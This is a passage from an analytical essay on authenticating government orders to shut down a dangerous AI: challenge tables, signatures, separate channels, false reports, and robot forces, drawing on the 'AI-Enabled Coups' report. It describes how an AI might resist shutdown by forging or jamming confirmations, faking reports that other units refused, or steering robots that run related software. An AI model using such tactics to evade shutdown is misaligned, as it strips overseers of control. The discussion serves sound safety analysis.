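Armies have long had ways to confirm that an order comes from the person it appears to come from. One is challenge and reply, in which the sender and receiver hold identical printed tables. The receiver reads out letters chosen at random, and the sender has to answer with the letter that the table gives for them. Without the table, a forger with a perfect copy of the general's voice would have to guess, with one chance in 26 of getting a single reply right and one in 17,576 of getting three right in a row.

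The sender of a written order can add a digital signature. The sender's computer combines the text with a secret key to produce a long number, which the receiver's computer checks with a matching public key. The check fails if even one word has been changed. But an AI that controlled the sender's computer could sign its own orders, and one that controlled the receiver's computer could mark a forged order as valid. Printed tables are slower to use, but they don't have to be stored on a computer.

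Soldiers can also confirm an order through a separate channel, such as a call to a number they already have, a military radio or a visit from an officer. If an AI had a 10 percent chance of controlling each of two independent channels, it would have only a 1 percent chance of controlling both. But some channels are not independent. A phone call and an email may travel over the same cable, in which case the second adds little assurance.

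An AI that could not forge a confirmation might still block one. If engineers must wait outside the data center until headquarters confirms the order, an AI could protect itself by jamming the radio. Engineers who have already authenticated the order could instead be told to go ahead unless they receive an authenticated cancellation. Jamming would then no longer save the AI, but it could prevent a president who had discovered a mistake from stopping the demolition. This second rule is therefore much safer when the order is to cut the power, which can be restored, than when it is to blow up the building.

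Civilians are easier to fool. Power company technicians do not carry code tables, so a caller who sounded like the police chief might persuade one to switch the electricity back on. To guard against this, a government could give the companies codes in advance, or post an officer in the control room whom the staff had met.

### False reports

Authentication shows who sent an order, but not whether the sender was right. If an AI altered a president's intelligence reports, the president might send a genuine order to destroy the wrong building, or never send one. The players in RAND's game did not question their briefing on who was attacking.

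Reports about other units might be the most useful ones to fake. In the two-unit game, A obeyed only if it saw more than a 60 percent chance that B would obey too. Suppose A starts at 80 percent and then hears that B has refused. If A thinks there is a chance r that the report is true, its estimate falls to 0.8 × (1 − r), which is below 0.6 whenever r is more than 0.25. So a commander could stay put even if he thought the report was probably false. Armies tend to authenticate orders more carefully than rumors, but commanders could arrange beforehand to confirm refusals with each other directly.

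An officer who disliked a genuine order could call it a forgery and insist on more checks, though good authentication would remove that excuse.

### Armies without people who can refuse

The soldiers in Köpenick could have asked for written orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about armies with no human soldiers to question an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, they point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the state, and fall if enough of them refuse. If machines could do all this work and obeyed only the ruler, people could no longer limit the ruler's power by refusing.

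"AI-Enabled Coups" argues that robots could replace soldiers and carry out illegal orders even if nobody had planned a coup. In one scenario, a country in a tense standoff with a rival hurries to buy robots that can replace soldiers. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The robots later carry out some illegal orders. A leader might not need many robots, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out. The developers could also build in a secret loyalty to themselves, or someone could hack robots already in service.

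All this assumes robots that can do everything a soldier does and AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025. Armies in 2026 mostly use AI for desk work and in drones. But a shutdown wouldn't require robot soldiers, since a remotely controlled circuit breaker would be enough. OpenAI's system for halting its models within 35 seconds can already carry out part of a shutdown without anyone entering the building.

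Machines would lack many of the reasons people might have to hesitate, such as concern for their pensions or uncertainty about what other units will do. Whether that is good depends on who controls the machines and whether the order is right.

| | People carry out the order | Machines loyal to the leader | Machines the AI controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is dangerous | Many comply, some stall | The AI is shut down quickly | Nothing happens, or the machines defend the site |
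| The leader is punishing a company | Some refuse, and a court has time to act | The company is shut down just as quickly | The machines may protect the company for the AI's own ends |

Colonel Kim's refusals to clear the helicopters in South Korea show that a person can withhold permission that a machine built to obey the president would have given at once.

One answer is to build machines that refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends that military AI follow the law, that governments buy it from several suppliers, and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would help against a president who ordered robots to arrest parliament. An order to demolish a data center is harder to judge because its legality may be in dispute. Depending on how cautious it was, a machine might refuse an order that the country urgently needed or carry out one that a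 court would have forbidden. The dispute over Claude was partly about who should set such limits, and the Pentagon didn't want a supplier to set them.

Machines may also fail all at once, because twenty robots running the same software in the same situation would tend to act alike. If that software had a 95 percent chance of complying, like each human unit in the earlier example, there would be about a 95 percent chance that all twenty robots complied and a 5 percent chance that none did. Sending more robots of the same kind would not reduce that 5 percent risk. The robots would be more reliable than people if every site had to be shut down, since the chance of all twenty human units complying is only 36 percent. They would be less reliable if 15 sites were enough, because at least 15 of the human units would almost certainly comply.

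The worst case is that the robots' software is related to the AI they have orders to stop. They might run on a copy of the same model, or get their instructions from servers in the building they were sent to attack. A misaligned AI might then make the robots refuse the order, or shutting it down might disable them too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of a similar risk for coup leaders, whose machines might turn out to be misaligned and take power for themselves.

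A government could avoid much of the risk of an AI being disloyal or hacked by using a manual switch that isn't connected to a network. But someone would have to be there to pull the switch, and could refuse.
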